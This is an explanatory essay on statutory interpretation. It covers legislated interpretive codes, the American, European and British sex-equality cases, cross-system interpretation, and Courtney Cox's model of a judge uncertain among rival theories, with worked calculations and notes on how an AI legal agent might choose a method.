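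Congress has enacted very few rules of this kind, and most of them are definitions. In *Federal Rules of Statutory Interpretation* (2002), the law professor Nicholas Rosenkranz argued that Congress should enact a code of interpretive rules comparable to the federal rules of evidence. He reasoned that judges' methods of interpretation resemble common law, which courts make when no statute applies and which Congress can usually replace with a statute. A code could also provide the predictability that Foster and Gluck seek from binding precedent, and the justices would not first have to agree on a method.

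The usual objection is that interpreting statutes is the job of judges. Borden raised it in *Kinsey*, quoting the Supreme Court's statement in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) that it is the judiciary's duty "to say what the law is." He suggested that section 1-2z might intrude on that duty because it could apply to almost every statute a court reads and could keep judges from reading them accurately.

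Rosenkranz replied that courts would still interpret the law, and the enacted rules would be part of the law they had to apply. Congress already defines terms for the whole federal code, and no one thinks this invades the judicial power. He accepted that Congress could not override an interpretive rule that the Constitution requires. His reply answers Borden's first worry well. Borden's second worry depends on the assumption that an accurate reading is one that matches what the legislature meant, which a textualist legislature might want to deny.

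But Rosenkranz's reply concerns whether Congress may write such rules, while the states' experience helps show whether they would work. Gluck doubts that legislated rules are the answer because so many courts resist them. Delaware's supreme court struck one down in 2005. Australia's experience suggests that codes don't always fail, though its judges had less to give up.

### When code and court disagree

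A codified rule gives an agent an instruction about method from a body with authority over the statutes it has to read. US federal law has no such instruction. The agent still needs a method for interpreting the codified rule itself. A textualist reading of section 1-2z might differ from one based on the section's legislative history, as the Connecticut court's ruling on the word "text" implies.

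In 2022, a Connecticut town clerk might ask an agent that schedules staff to send two employees to empty the ballot boxes. If the agent asks only what the text most naturally means, it could side with McDonald or with D'Auria, and section 1-2z does not settle which. In this case the agent can follow both the code and the courts by asking whether a second reading is reasonable. It will then find the statute ambiguous, read the 2021 hearing and send the employees, which is the answer the court reached.

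In Texas, an agent sometimes can't follow both the legislature's method and the court's. Suppose the text of a penal statute is clear, but the legislative history suggests a different meaning. The code permits the agent to weigh that history, but the state's highest criminal court, which would hear its user's appeal, will ignore it. The agent should rely on the court's reading, because that reading will decide whether the user has committed a crime and because the court has ruled that the code does not bind it. An agent that preferred the code would be overruling the court on a point of constitutional law. It might also be tempted to use the code only when the history suggested that the user's conduct was legal.

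An agent has less reason to follow the court when judges evade a rule without declaring it invalid. Section 1-2z is still law in Connecticut, and in *Ramos* the court enforced it to exclude evidence that some justices might have wanted to consider. An agent there should apply the test for ambiguity honestly and rely on the text alone when only one reading is reasonable. It should not conclude from the 2008 figures that it can always consult legislative history.

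An agent may also have to read one state's statute for a dispute that another state's courts will decide. Hart (2015), in *Methodological Stare Decisis and Intersystemic Statutory Interpretation in the Choice-of-Law Context*, found that courts are inconsistent about which state's method they apply. An Illinois court read an Oregon statute using Oregon's *PGE* steps. A Connecticut appellate court applied Maine's rules to a Maine statute in 2004, but in 2007 the Connecticut Supreme Court applied Connecticut's rules to a Delaware statute. Hart recommends using the method of the state that enacted the statute, because a law's meaning depends partly on how that state's courts read it. That is a sensible default for an agent, though it would have predicted the wrong method in the 2007 Connecticut case.

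## The word "sex" before American, European and British courts

Courts in different countries have less in common than those in Oregon and Maine, which share a language and most of a legal tradition. Courts in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all had to decide what sex equality laws cover. They were not all answering the same question, so their answers may conflict less than they seem to.

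| Case | Words at issue | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P v S* (EU, 1996) | Equal treatment for men and women, without discrimination "on grounds of sex" | Is it unlawful to dismiss someone for undergoing gender reassignment? | Yes |
| *Grant* (EU, 1998) | Equal pay for men and women | Is it unlawful to refuse a job perk to an employee's same-sex partner? | No |
| *Bostock* (US, 2020) | Firing an individual "because of such individual's ... sex" | Is it unlawful to fire someone for being gay or transgender? | Yes |
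| *For Women Scotland* (UK, 2025) | "Woman," defined as "a female of any age" | Does the word include a trans woman whose female gender the state has certified? | No |

In the first three cases, the judges had to decide whether an employer's reason for treating someone worse counted as sex, while in the fourth they had to decide who belongs to a group. A judge could accept both *Bostock* and *For Women Scotland* without contradiction, since Gorsuch assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" meant the biological difference between male and female.

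### P v S: reasoning from the principle of equality

P worked as a manager at an educational establishment that Cornwall County Council ran in England. In April 1992 she told its director that she intended to undergo gender reassignment, beginning with a period of living as a woman. That September she received three months' notice of dismissal. Her employers gave redundancy as the reason. There was some redundancy, but the true reason was the planned reassignment.

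The industrial tribunal that heard her claim thought British law did not cover it. It read the Sex Discrimination Act 1975 as applying only when an employer treats people differently because they belong to one sex or the other. English law still regarded P as male, and her employer would also have dismissed a woman who underwent reassignment. But in 1976 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had adopted a directive on equal treatment for men and women at work. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law. The tribunal asked the European Court of Justice, the highest authority on EU law, whether the directive went further than the British Act.

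In *P. v S. and Cornwall County Council* (1996), the European Court of Justice had to decide whether the directive against sex discrimination covered the dismissal of P for undergoing gender reassignment. The UK government and the European Commission both argued that it did not. The government stressed that the employer would have treated a woman in P's position the same way, which is essentially the argument Alito made in *Bostock*. The Court rejected it in six short paragraphs. It described the directive as "simply the expression" of the principle of equality in one field, and noted that freedom from sex discrimination is a fundamental right the Court has a duty to protect. It therefore held that the directive covered more than discrimination against people for being of one sex or the other. It added that tolerating P's dismissal would fail to respect her dignity and freedom.

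The judges also wrote that an employer who dismisses someone for gender reassignment treats that person worse than people of the sex he or she was deemed to belong to before. In P's case those people are men who are not changing sex, and comparing her with them shows only that she lost her job because of the reassignment, which the Court had already accepted. Gorsuch's comparison, with a colleague whose sex at birth was female, connects the dismissal to sex more directly. The European ruling therefore rests mainly on the principle of equality. This is purposivist reasoning at a high level of generality, and it is open to the objection that Gleeson raised in Australia, since few laws pursue so broad a purpose without limit.

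### Grant: the same court stops

Lisa Grant worked for South-West Trains, a British railway company that gave employees and their spouses free or cheap travel. Brems (1998), in *Case Law*, quotes the company's rule, which also covered a "common law opposite sex spouse" if the employee declared a meaningful relationship of at least two years. Grant made that declaration about her female partner, but the company refused the concession. According to *Grant v South West Trains Ltd*, a report by the trade-union law firm Thompsons, she argued that *P v S* already covered differences in treatment based on sexual orientation.

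According to the European Court of Justice's press release on the *Grant* judgment (1998), the judges first found that the rule did not discriminate directly on the basis of sex, because the company would also refuse a man who lived with a man. They then found that European law did not require employers to treat stable same-sex relationships like marriages or like relationships between unmarried men and women. The Community had adopted no such rule, national laws varied widely, and the European Commission of Human Rights did not consider that stable same-sex relationships came within the right to respect for family life. Finally, they held that European law "as it stands at present" did not cover discrimination based on sexual orientation.

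The first stage is hard to reconcile with *P v S*. In 1996 the UK government argued that the employer would have treated a man and a woman alike, and the judges ruled against it. In 1998 they accepted the same argument. The Advocate General, a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule, had sided with Grant. The judges could also have ruled for Grant by describing the purpose of the equal pay rules as broadly as they had described that of the 1976 directive.

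At the second stage, the judges considered how the law around the equal pay rules had developed, as a dynamic interpreter would, but found that it had not developed far enough. They were cautious because they thought any further change was for the legislature alone. They noted that the Treaty of Amsterdam, once in force, would let the member states' governments act against discrimination based on sexual orientation. In 2000 those governments adopted a directive banning it at work.

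### How European judges read a text in 24 languages

The European Court usually says that a judge must consider a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the rules it belongs to. Wording comes first in this list, but it has less authority than in American courts, partly because EU legislation exists in 24 official languages.

The leading case is *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (*Judgment of the Court of Justice, CILFIT, Case 283/81*, 1982), which arose from a dispute between Italian wool importers and the country's health ministry. The European Court of Justice limited the duty of national courts of last instance to send it questions about Community law. Such a court may answer a question itself if the answer is obvious, but it must first be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the courts of the other member states and to the European Court. Reading a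 provision involves comparing its language versions, because all of them are equally authentic. National judges must also consider how far European law has developed by the date on which they apply the provision. In *Loper Bright*, by contrast, Roberts wrote that the meaning of American statutes is fixed at enactment.

Few judges can read all 24 language versions. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the European Court accepted that a national court need not examine each one, though it must take account of differences it knows about, particularly those the parties have pointed out. The Court added that another possible reading does not create reasonable doubt if it is not plausible enough given the provision's context and purpose. This is a stricter test for doubt than Connecticut's, under which a second reading need not be strong.

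An older case shows the risk of reading only one language version. In the 1960s the Community let member states sell cheap butter to people on welfare. The German text required buyers to show a coupon bearing their name, while other versions required only a coupon that referred to the person in some way. In *Erich Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969), the European Court refused to consider any version in isolation. It looked for the real intention and aim behind the scheme in light of all four versions that then existed, and concluded that the scheme did not require names. The Court later applied a similar rule to a regulation on milk levies. According to a summary of that judgment on Lexploria, a legal database, judges must interpret a provision whose language versions diverge by the purpose and general scheme of the rules around it.

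A textualist could look for a meaning that all the language versions share. If there is none, the words alone cannot settle the question, and choosing the French text over the Polish one would ignore their equal authority. European judges would therefore need to consider a law's purpose even if they had no theoretical objection to textualism.

### For Women Scotland: a coherent meaning for "woman"

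The British case concerned how two Acts interact. The Equality Act 2010 protects people against discrimination based on listed "protected characteristics," which include sex, gender reassignment and sexual orientation as separate items. Under the Gender Recognition Act 2004, a trans person can obtain a gender recognition certificate. Section 9(1) then makes the acquired gender the person's gender "for all purposes," but section 9(3) makes that rule subject to provisions in other legislation.

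A Scottish Act of 2018 set the objective that women should hold half the non-executive seats on public boards. The Scottish government's guidance counted trans women with a gender recognition certificate as women. For Women Scotland, a feminist campaign group, challenged the guidance and lost twice in the Scottish courts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces the Equality Act 2010, had given advice consistent with the government's view. On April 16, 2025, the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the guidance was wrong.

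Hodge, Rose and Simler (2025), in *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers*, began by setting out the British method, mostly by quoting earlier cases. Judges look for the meaning of the words Parliament used, reading them in the context of the section, the neighboring sections and the whole Act. Citizens should be able to rely on what they read in an Act, so explanatory notes, law reform reports and government policy papers play a secondary role. A judge may consult these materials whether or not the text is ambiguous, and they may reveal an ambiguity, but they cannot displace a clear meaning that produces no absurdity. If real doubt remains, evidence of purpose from outside the provision deserves significant weight. Throughout, the judge asks what "a reasonable legislature as a body" would be trying to convey.

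This is close to Oregon's method after *Gaines*, and it does not match any of the four theories. A textualist would accept the priority of clear words but not the policy papers, and a purposivist would want to use the papers more freely. The "reasonable legislature" is an example of the constructed "objective" intention that Fallon described.

The government's strongest argument was the phrase "for all purposes" in section 9(1). No provision of the 2010 Act addresses that section. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the justices held that Parliament did not need to exclude the section 9(1) rule expressly. The exception in section 9(3) also applies where the terms, context and purpose of another Act show that it should, including where the rule would make that Act incoherent or unworkable. The justices could therefore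 decide the case by asking how well each meaning of "sex" worked across the whole 2010 Act.

The justices concluded that only biological sex, meaning sex at birth, worked throughout the Act. The pregnancy provisions protect women, so on the government's reading they would not cover a pregnant trans man with a certificate. Employers and service providers would also have had to treat trans people with certificates differently from those without, although certificates are private and no one may ask about them. The justices thought the government's reading would also interfere with lesbian-only associations and cause difficulties for hostels, changing rooms and women's sport. *Supreme Court issues judgment in appeal by For Women Scotland* (The Edinburgh Reporter, 2025) quotes their more textual argument. The definition does not contain the word "biological," but they thought the ordinary meaning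 of its "plain and unambiguous words" corresponds to biological characteristics.

The argument from workability is strong for pregnancy and much weaker for board appointments. Only 8,464 people had ever obtained a certificate by June 2024, and counting the few who might sit on Scottish boards would have been easy. The Scottish appeal court had allowed "woman" to mean different things in different sections. The justices refused, so they applied the meaning that pregnancy required to the boards as well. They accepted that the presumption in favor of one meaning varies in strength with context, and it is stronger for a term that the statute defines, as it defines "woman". But a reader who gave the presumption less weight could have agreed with them about pregnancy and still upheld the guidance.

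In *P v S*, the European judges treated discrimination for gender reassignment as a kind of sex discrimination. The UK government responded with regulations in 1999 that added gender reassignment to the Sex Discrimination Act as a separate ground and left the definitions of "man" and "woman" unchanged. The justices took that separate listing as part of the context showing that "sex" had kept its older meaning in 2010.

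Critics dispute both the method and the scope of the ruling. Wigley (2025), in *For Women Scotland a legal critique*, a barrister's article for the campaign group Good Law Project, objects that the justices declined to consider section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998. That section requires courts to read legislation compatibly with European human rights "so far as it is possible to do so." It is an enacted rule of method, like those in Connecticut and Texas, and it can require a judge to depart from the ordinary meaning. Applying it might not have changed the result, since the justices could have found no violation of anyone's rights, but it is part of the British method.

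The UK Labour Law Blog's *The UK Supreme Court Judgment Has Brought Much Needed Confusion* (2025) criticizes people for reading a judgment about board quotas as a requirement to exclude trans people from most single-sex services. The question was narrow, but the justices answered it by fixing the meaning of "sex" for the whole 2010 Act. The High Court described the result in the same general terms in *Good Law Project Limited v Commissioner for Equality and Human Rights*, writing that "woman" in the Act covers only biological women. What that meaning requires of a particular service depends on the exceptions in the Act.

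### Where method made the difference

*Bostock* and *For Women Scotland* reached different results mainly because the statutes differ. Gorsuch and the British justices both started from ordinary meaning and gave policy papers or legislative history little or no weight. But Title VII does not list sexual orientation or gender reassignment, so workers like Aimee Stephens had to rely on the word "sex." A British worker in her position can rely on gender reassignment, which British law lists as a separate ground. The British justices added that a trans woman can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats her badly because they perceive her to be a woman.

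In *P v S* and the transgender part of *Bostock*, by contrast, two different methods led to the same answer on nearly the same question. The European judges reasoned from equality and dignity, while Gorsuch reasoned from but-for causation.

*Grant* and the gay employees' claims in *Bostock* are the best candidates for a real conflict of method. In each, an employer treated a gay worker worse than it would have treated a worker of the other sex with the same partner. Gorsuch relied heavily on the word "individual," whereas the European equal pay rules refer to men and women, which gives more support to a judge who compares the sexes as groups. But that difference does not explain why the European Court accepted this group comparison in *Grant* after rejecting it in *P v S*, which also concerned a law on equal treatment "for men and women." The most likely explanation is that the judges were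 reluctant to go further than national laws, which disagreed about same-sex couples. If so, the European method allowed the judges to act on that reluctance but did not specify how much weight to give it.

### When one court reads another's statute

Courts often have to apply law that another legal system made, and they disagree about whether they must also use that system's method of interpretation. Since *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), American federal courts have had to apply state law to questions of state law. Gluck (2011), in *Intersystemic Statutory Interpretation*, examined a decade of cases in which state and federal courts interpreted each other's statutes. She asks whether a federal court interpreting a Michigan injury statute could use the rule against absurd results, as federal judges often do with federal statutes, if Michigan's highest court had just abandoned that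 rule.

Gluck found that federal courts interpreting state statutes sometimes applied the state's interpretive principles and sometimes their own, and almost never explained the choice. They are much more careful with contracts. She finds it hard to imagine a federal court ignoring Wisconsin's parol evidence rule, which limits the use of evidence from outside a written contract. Yet federal courts routinely overlook how a state treats legislative history, which is also evidence from outside a text. She thinks judges may want to keep their flexibility or may not think of statutory method as law, though she believes they should treat it as law.

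The US Supreme Court has given state courts no general method for interpreting federal statutes. Most choose among many principles, and they need not agree with the federal appeals court for their region. A state court and a federal court in the same city can therefore read the same federal statute differently. This matters because state courts do most of the interpretation of federal statutes, according to a study Gluck cites.

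Oregon's judges tried to be more faithful to federal practice, but federal courts have not prescribed a single method of interpretation. In a 2009 case about the Columbia River Gorge, the state supreme court said it would follow "the methodology that federal courts have prescribed." Dobbins (2011), in *Methodology as Model; Model as Methodology*, traced that statement back through decisions from 2005, 1999 and 1997. The 1997 opinion had only mentioned, in parentheses, how the court once handled a federal law on employee benefits. Dobbins attributes the mistake to habit, because Oregon's judges had used the *PGE* method since 1993 and assumed that other courts had something like it. He searched a database for "methodology" near words about interpretation or meaning, and all but two of the 356 documents he found came after 1992.

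The Oregon court did identify one real federal rule, *Chevron* deference. It called that deference "foreign to the administrative law of this state" but considered itself bound to apply it to a federal statute. After *Loper Bright*, a court that follows federal method has to abandon the deference too. An agent that learned the federal method from the 2009 opinion would be wrong about both the consensus and the deference.

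Gluck argues that federal courts should by default use a state's method when they read its statutes. Varsava (2022), in *Stare Decisis and Intersystemic Adjudication*, argues that a duty to apply another system's law does not always include a duty to use its methods, and that the answer depends on what law is. She considers methods of reading precedents but expects her argument to extend to statutes and to the law of foreign countries. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held that what counts as law in a system depends on the tests its officials accept. On his theory, a judge applying another system's law should generally use the methods of that system's judges, because those methods help determine what its law is. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought that the law is whatever follows from the best justification of a community's legal practice. On his theory, a judge often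 has to apply the method she believes is right, even to another system's law.

Her main example is the fractured decision, in which most judges agree on a result but no majority agrees on the reasons. Some courts treat the middle opinion as binding even if only one judge wrote it, and others look for points that a majority of judges agreed on. The part of Roberts's tariff opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined raises this kind of question. To decide how much that part counts, an agent would need a method for reading precedents as well as one for reading statutes.

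### An agent with users in several countries

A company with staff in Ohio, Leeds and Lyon might use one AI agent for personnel questions, with a single method of interpretation chosen by its developers. If they chose Gorsuch's textualism, the agent would probably have told South-West Trains in 1998 that refusing a perk to Grant's partner was sex discrimination, because the partner would have received it if Grant had been a man. The European Court held the refusal lawful. If they chose the approach in *P v S*, the agent would do badly in the United States. Because reimbursement served the statute's aim, the agent would probably have wrongly predicted that the parents in *Murphy* would recover their expert's fees.

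Developers could instead have the agent switch methods according to the legal system. It would then need to know whose statute it is reading and which court makes the final decision on its meaning, and the statute and the court can belong to different systems. P worked for an English council and sued before an English tribunal, but a court in Luxembourg decided the point that mattered, on a text the member states had adopted jointly. Similarly, French legislation protects the employee in Lyon today and French judges will hear any claim, but where that legislation carries out an EU directive, the European Court decides what the directive means. The agent would also have to treat the French text of the directive as one of 24 language versions. The employee in Leeds used to be in the same position, but since the UK left the EU, a tribunal there can no longer refer a question like P's to Luxembourg.

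Research can reduce most doubt about which system's law applies, because courts have rules for choosing the governing law and the agent can ask where an employee works. Comparing 24 language versions may also be easier for multilingual software than for national judges, whom the European Court excused from the task in 2021. If the versions differed, the agent would have reason to look more closely at the purpose of the rules.

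An agent can know which courts interpret a statute and still not know how they will read it. In 2024, an agent helping a Scottish public board count its women members would have known that the 2010 Act applied and that British courts interpret it. The ministers' guidance, the commission's advice and two Scottish courts all supported counting a trans woman with a certificate as a woman. The agent would have been reasonable to follow them, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that reading the next year, using a method it called "well-established."

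## Courtney Cox's uncertain judge: weighing rival methods like rival moral theories

An agent that reads statutes as a court would can leave the choice of method to judges, but judges have to choose for themselves when no higher court has settled the question. In *The Uncertain Judge* (2023), the law professor Courtney Cox imagines a judge who knows the facts, the law and every theory of judging, and who wants only to decide correctly, but is unsure which theory is right. Her uncertainty usually makes no difference because the theories she finds plausible agree on the result, but she still has to rule when they disagree.

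Moral philosophers have asked the same question about people unsure which ethical theory is right, and Cox applies their work to law. She calls a complete theory of how to decide cases a "jurisprudence." It includes a method of reading statutes, such as textualism, along with views on precedent, discretion and the consequences of a ruling. She assumes that each jurisprudence gives guidance in every case. Real judges' views have gaps, and she treats a gap as doubt between several complete versions of a view. A textualist who has not decided whether words carry their ordinary or their legal sense therefore has some credence in each of two versions of textualism. A judge who was sure of textualism but unsure which trait to hold constant in *Bostock* would also have been uncertain in Cox's sense.

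### Two meanings of "ought"

Cox treats a judge's uncertainty as a problem separate from legal reasoning itself, which many lawyers would deny. They would say that an unsure judge does more legal reasoning until she reaches a view, and then acts on it. Cox replies that if sincere belief made a decision right, no sincere judge could ever be wrong. A judge who honestly thought in 1950 that the Constitution allowed segregated schools would have decided correctly, which hardly anyone now accepts.

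Cox also uses a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. A judge is certain that sending a case back to the trial court is permissible, and 90% sure that reversing the judgment instead is permissible too. Under a natural rule of caution, she should not choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly fine. If that rule is part of the law, she must conclude that reversing is impermissible, which is inconsistent with her belief that it is probably permissible.

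Cox resolves the puzzle by separating two meanings of "ought." A judge *judicially* ought to do whatever the correct theory of judging requires. She *rationally* ought to do what is sensible given her doubts about that theory and her wish to comply with it. If the rule of caution concerns what she rationally ought to do, she can believe that reversing is probably lawful and still have good reason not to reverse.

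Some familiar legal rules may also be ways of coping with doubt about which interpretive method is right. Cox leaves this open for doctrines such as avoiding constitutional questions, but it would matter for the rule of lenity. In Connecticut's *Courchesne* case, Justice Borden thought lenity did not apply because his method had removed his doubts about the statute. If lenity also covers doubt about method, it could protect a defendant whose judge was unsure whether Borden's method was right.

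### Why not follow the likeliest theory?

Cox uses a series of simple cases to argue against what philosophers call My Favourite Theory, the advice to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be right. Developers who commit an agent to the method they find most convincing are in effect following this advice.

Suppose a judge has a credence of .51 in a theory under which options A and B are both fine, and .49 in a theory under which only A is. Under My Favourite Theory, she may choose B, which carries a 49% risk of error and has no advantage over A. A defender could fix this case by using the second theory to break ties, but that does not help with the other cases.

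In another case, the judge has a credence of .45 in a theory that requires B, and credences of .30 and .25 in two theories that require A. Under My Favourite Theory she must choose B, even though she thinks B is more likely to be wrong than right.

My Favourite Theory also ignores how bad a mistake would be. A judge might be 90% sure of a theory under which B is right and A is only slightly wrong, and 10% sure of one under which B is a terrible injustice. Cox claims that the judge should at least consider the risk of that injustice, though whether to choose A depends on the numbers.

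Another weakness, which Cox mentions only briefly, is that the favorite depends on how one counts theories. Suppose an agent's credences are .40 in textualism, .35 in purposivism and .25 in intentionalism, which makes textualism the favorite. If the developers split textualism into Grove's formalistic and flexible versions and give each .20, purposivism becomes the favorite, although no one has changed their mind. Developers could not dismiss this as a trick of labeling, because *Bostock* shows that the split is real.

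### The software case

Cox's main worked example simplifies a dispute that reached the US Supreme Court twice. A company copies a rival's software commands, such as "Copy" and "Print," so that customers used to the rival's commands and menus can switch to its product without relearning everything. The rival sues for copyright infringement. The justices split 4–4 on such a case in *Lotus v. Borland* (1996). In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Justice Breyer's majority declined to decide whether copyright covered the code Google had copied. It held that, either way, the copying was "fair use," an exception that permits some copying of protected work.

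Cox's judge can issue one of three rulings. She can hold that copyright does not cover this kind of software, that copyright may cover it but the copying was fair use, or that the company infringed. She has credences in three theories, which Cox names after judges who took these positions. Michael Boudin, an appeals judge in *Lotus*, joined a ruling that the commands were not copyrightable but wrote separately about deciding the case on fair use. Breyer preferred the narrower ground of fair use. Justice Thomas dissented in *Google*. Cox made up the credences and scores and does not attribute them to the real judges.

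| Ruling | Boudin's theory (credence .7) | Breyer's theory (.2) | Thomas's theory (.1) | Expected rightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not copyrightable | 10 | 5 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Fair use | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8.1 |
| Infringement | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |

Each column shows how right the rulings are if that theory is correct. The gaps matter more than the numbers themselves. Under Boudin's theory, for example, fair use is a close second and infringement is far behind. To find a ruling's expected rightness, the judge multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds the results:

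- Not copyrightable: (.7 × 10) + (.2 × 5) + (.1 × 0) = 8.0
- Fair use: (.7 × 8) + (.2 × 10) + (.1 × 5) = 8.1
- Infringement: (.7 × 0) + (.2 × 0) + (.1 × 10) = 1.0

Under this rule the judge should choose fair use, even though she is 70% confident in a theory that ranks "not copyrightable" highest. That choice is a small mistake if Boudin's theory is right, but it avoids a larger one if either of the other theories is. Felipe Jiménez, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, applied this to statutes and concluded that an uncertain textualist may sometimes have to decide as a purposivist would.

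The two meanings of "ought" also help Cox explain her own reaction to *Google*. She had joined a brief arguing that the software was not copyrightable, and she thinks the Court should have said so. But she admits that she might have ruled as Breyer did, given how hard the question was. She can consistently hold that the ruling was legally mistaken but a reasonable choice for a judge in doubt.

### A margin of one tenth

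Fair use wins by only 0.1, and a small change in the judge's credences would reverse the result. This calculation is not in Cox's article, but it follows from her scores. Fair use scores 2 points lower than "not copyrightable" under Boudin's theory and 5 points higher under each of the others, so it wins only if the judge's credence in Boudin's theory is below 5/7, or about 71.4%. With credences of .72, .18 and .10, "not copyrightable" wins by 8.10 to 8.06.

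Cox accepts that no judge knows her credences to within two percentage points, and suggests that judges work with ranges, such as 55% to 85%. A range helps when the same ruling wins throughout it. In this case, a judge with that range for Boudin's theory would get no answer, because the winning ruling changes within it.

The result in her other main example is just as sensitive to small changes in the scores. She imagines an originalist named Diomedes deciding *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case. He has a credence of .7 in originalism, which he thinks requires him to uphold segregation. He also has a credence of .2 in a theory that develops the Constitution case by case and .1 in natural law, both of which require him to strike segregation down. Striking it down scores 3 under originalism, 8 under the case-by-case theory and 10 under natural law. Upholding it scores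 6, 2 and 0. Weighted by his credences, striking it down scores 4.7 and upholding it scores 4.6, so he votes to strike it down. Cox observes in a footnote that if upholding segregation scored 7 instead of 6 under originalism, he would vote to uphold it, by 5.3 to 4.7.

A defender of the method can say that close results are not a problem, because when two options score 8.1 and 8.0 the judge loses little by choosing the wrong one. That is reasonable for the copyright case but less reassuring for *Brown*, where most people think one answer was far better and would want a method whose result did not depend on the difference between a 6 and a 7.

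### Putting theories on one scale

The calculation also assumes that a point under Boudin's theory is worth the same as a point under Thomas's. Without that assumption, multiplying and adding the scores makes no more sense than averaging a temperature in Celsius with one in Fahrenheit. Within one theory, the numbers show only the order of the options and the relative size of the gaps between them, so scores of 11, 8.8 and 0 represent Boudin's theory as well as 10, 8 and 0 do. But with 11, 8.8 and 0 in the table, "not copyrightable" wins by 8.70 to 8.66, so the answer depends on a choice of units that the theory doesn't settle.

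Cox assumes a common scale to keep her example simple and does not defend the assumption. She reports that the philosopher John Broome has called the problem of comparing theories on a common scale "devastating." The problem gets worse if one theory allows for much graver wrongs than another, because that theory can then dominate decisions even when the judge thinks it is probably wrong.

Philosophers have proposed several ways around the problem. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose a mixed approach, which Cox considers the most promising so far. When theories score options on a shared scale, they choose the option with the highest expected score, as Cox's judge does. When a theory only ranks the options, they use the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to how many others it beats.

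Cox does not apply Borda voting to the software case, but the calculation is simple. With three rulings, the one ranked first under a theory gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. Weighted by the original credences, "not copyrightable" gets (.7 × 2) + (.2 × 1) = 1.6. Fair use gets (.7 × 1) + (.2 × 2) + (.1 × 1) = 1.2, and infringement gets 0.2, so "not copyrightable" wins. Fair use won before because it is a close second under Boudin's theory, but Borda voting counts only the order of the rulings.

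Borda voting is also sensitive to how many options there are. Suppose the judge adds two weaker versions of the fair use opinion to her list, and every theory ranks them just below the original. With five options and scores from 4 down to 0, fair use now beats "not copyrightable" by 3.2 to 3.0. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose to prevent this by making near-copies share one place in the vote, but someone then has to decide which opinions are near-copies.

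For theories that supply meaningful gaps but no common scale, the same three philosophers recommend variance normalization. This method rescales each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Each theory then has equal weight before the credences are applied. If the spread is measured over Cox's three rulings, fair use wins again, by 0.57 to 0.53. The drawback is that some theories imply very little is at stake in most decisions, and equalizing the spread makes those small differences count as much as another theory's large ones.

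Nick Bostrom and Ord developed another proposal, an imagined parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and trade votes as though an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the vote. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but this assumption is meant to keep the largest group from winning everything. The theories don't need a common scale, since each delegate judges a bargain by her own theory's scores.

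In the software case, Boudin's 70 delegates out of 100 would probably refuse to compromise. If everyone voted for a first choice, these delegates would expect (.7 × 10) + (.2 × 8) = 8.6 by their own scores, more than the 8 they would get from fair use. They might still give way in exchange for support on another case. Such trades make sense within one person's moral life but would be strange for an agent with many customers, since one customer might lose a lawful purchase to repay textualism's delegates for a concession in another customer's case.

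The table sets out these results. Only the second row is Cox's own calculation.

| Rule | Not copyrightable | Fair use | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest theory | .7 credence | .2 credence | Not copyrightable |
| Expected rightness (.7, .2, .1) | 8.0 | 8.1 | Fair use |
| Expected rightness (.72, .18, .10) | 8.10 | 8.06 | Not copyrightable |
| Borda voting | 1.6 | 1.2 | Not copyrightable |
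| Variance normalization | 0.53 | 0.57 | Fair use |
| Parliament, on this case alone | 70 votes | at most 30 | Not copyrightable |

### Gustafsson's second thoughts

My Favourite Theory needs no comparison between theories, which is one reason Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version of it in 2014. Gustafsson later argued against it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) because, over a series of choices, it can lead a person to do worse by the standards of every theory she finds plausible. Cox cites his change of mind in *Super-Dicta* (2025) as a sign of how hard the problem is.

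The following example, which is not Gustafsson's, shows how this can happen. In one week, an agent is 51% confident in textualism and 49% in purposivism. It then reads a persuasive article, and the next week the percentages are reversed. Each week it gets a request on which the two methods disagree. Following the favored method would gain 1 point by that method's standard and lose 10 by the other's. If the agent follows its favorite both times, it gains 1 point and loses 10 by each method's standard, so a textualist and a purposivist would both have preferred that it follow the other method each time.

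Gustafsson extends the objection to Borda voting and variance normalization. Both rules give the same bad advice in this example because, with only two options, neither distinguishes 1 point from 10. The choice is therefore between rules that can do worse by every theory's standards and maximizing expected rightness, which avoids the mistake but needs a common scale that no one has been able to justify.

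A person who doubts which theory is right may also doubt which rule for combining theories is right, and then how to choose among those rules. Critics say this regress never ends, so it is better to stay with one theory. Cox calls the objection "something of a cop-out," because the same regress threatens ordinary decisions under risk, and people have still found it worthwhile to improve their methods for those. Her reply is a good reason to continue the research, but a developer who has to release an agent must still stop somewhere and pick a combining rule, a set of credences and a set of scores. An aggregating agent is committed to those choices in much the way a textualist agent is committed to textualism.

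### Theories without degrees

Expected rightness also requires that some wrong decisions be worse than others. Cox finds this plausible because lawyers condemn a few decisions as among the worst in history and criticize others mildly. But some duty-based theories in ethics may not allow for degrees of wrongness, and a judge, such as a strict textualist, might likewise think that a reading is simply correct or incorrect.

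One response is to choose the ruling most likely to be permissible, but the answer then depends on which rulings each theory permits. If each theory permits only the top-scoring ruling in its column of the software table, "not copyrightable" has a 70% chance of being permissible and fair use has 20%. In a simpler version of the example, Cox assumes that Boudin's theory permits both rulings. Fair use would then have a 90% chance of being permissible and would win.

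A more basic difficulty is that textualism and the other methods of reading statutes are theories of what a statute means, and they do not include a view about how bad it is to misread one. Cox avoids this by scoring whole jurisprudences. Someone building an agent would have to specify separately how serious each mistake is.

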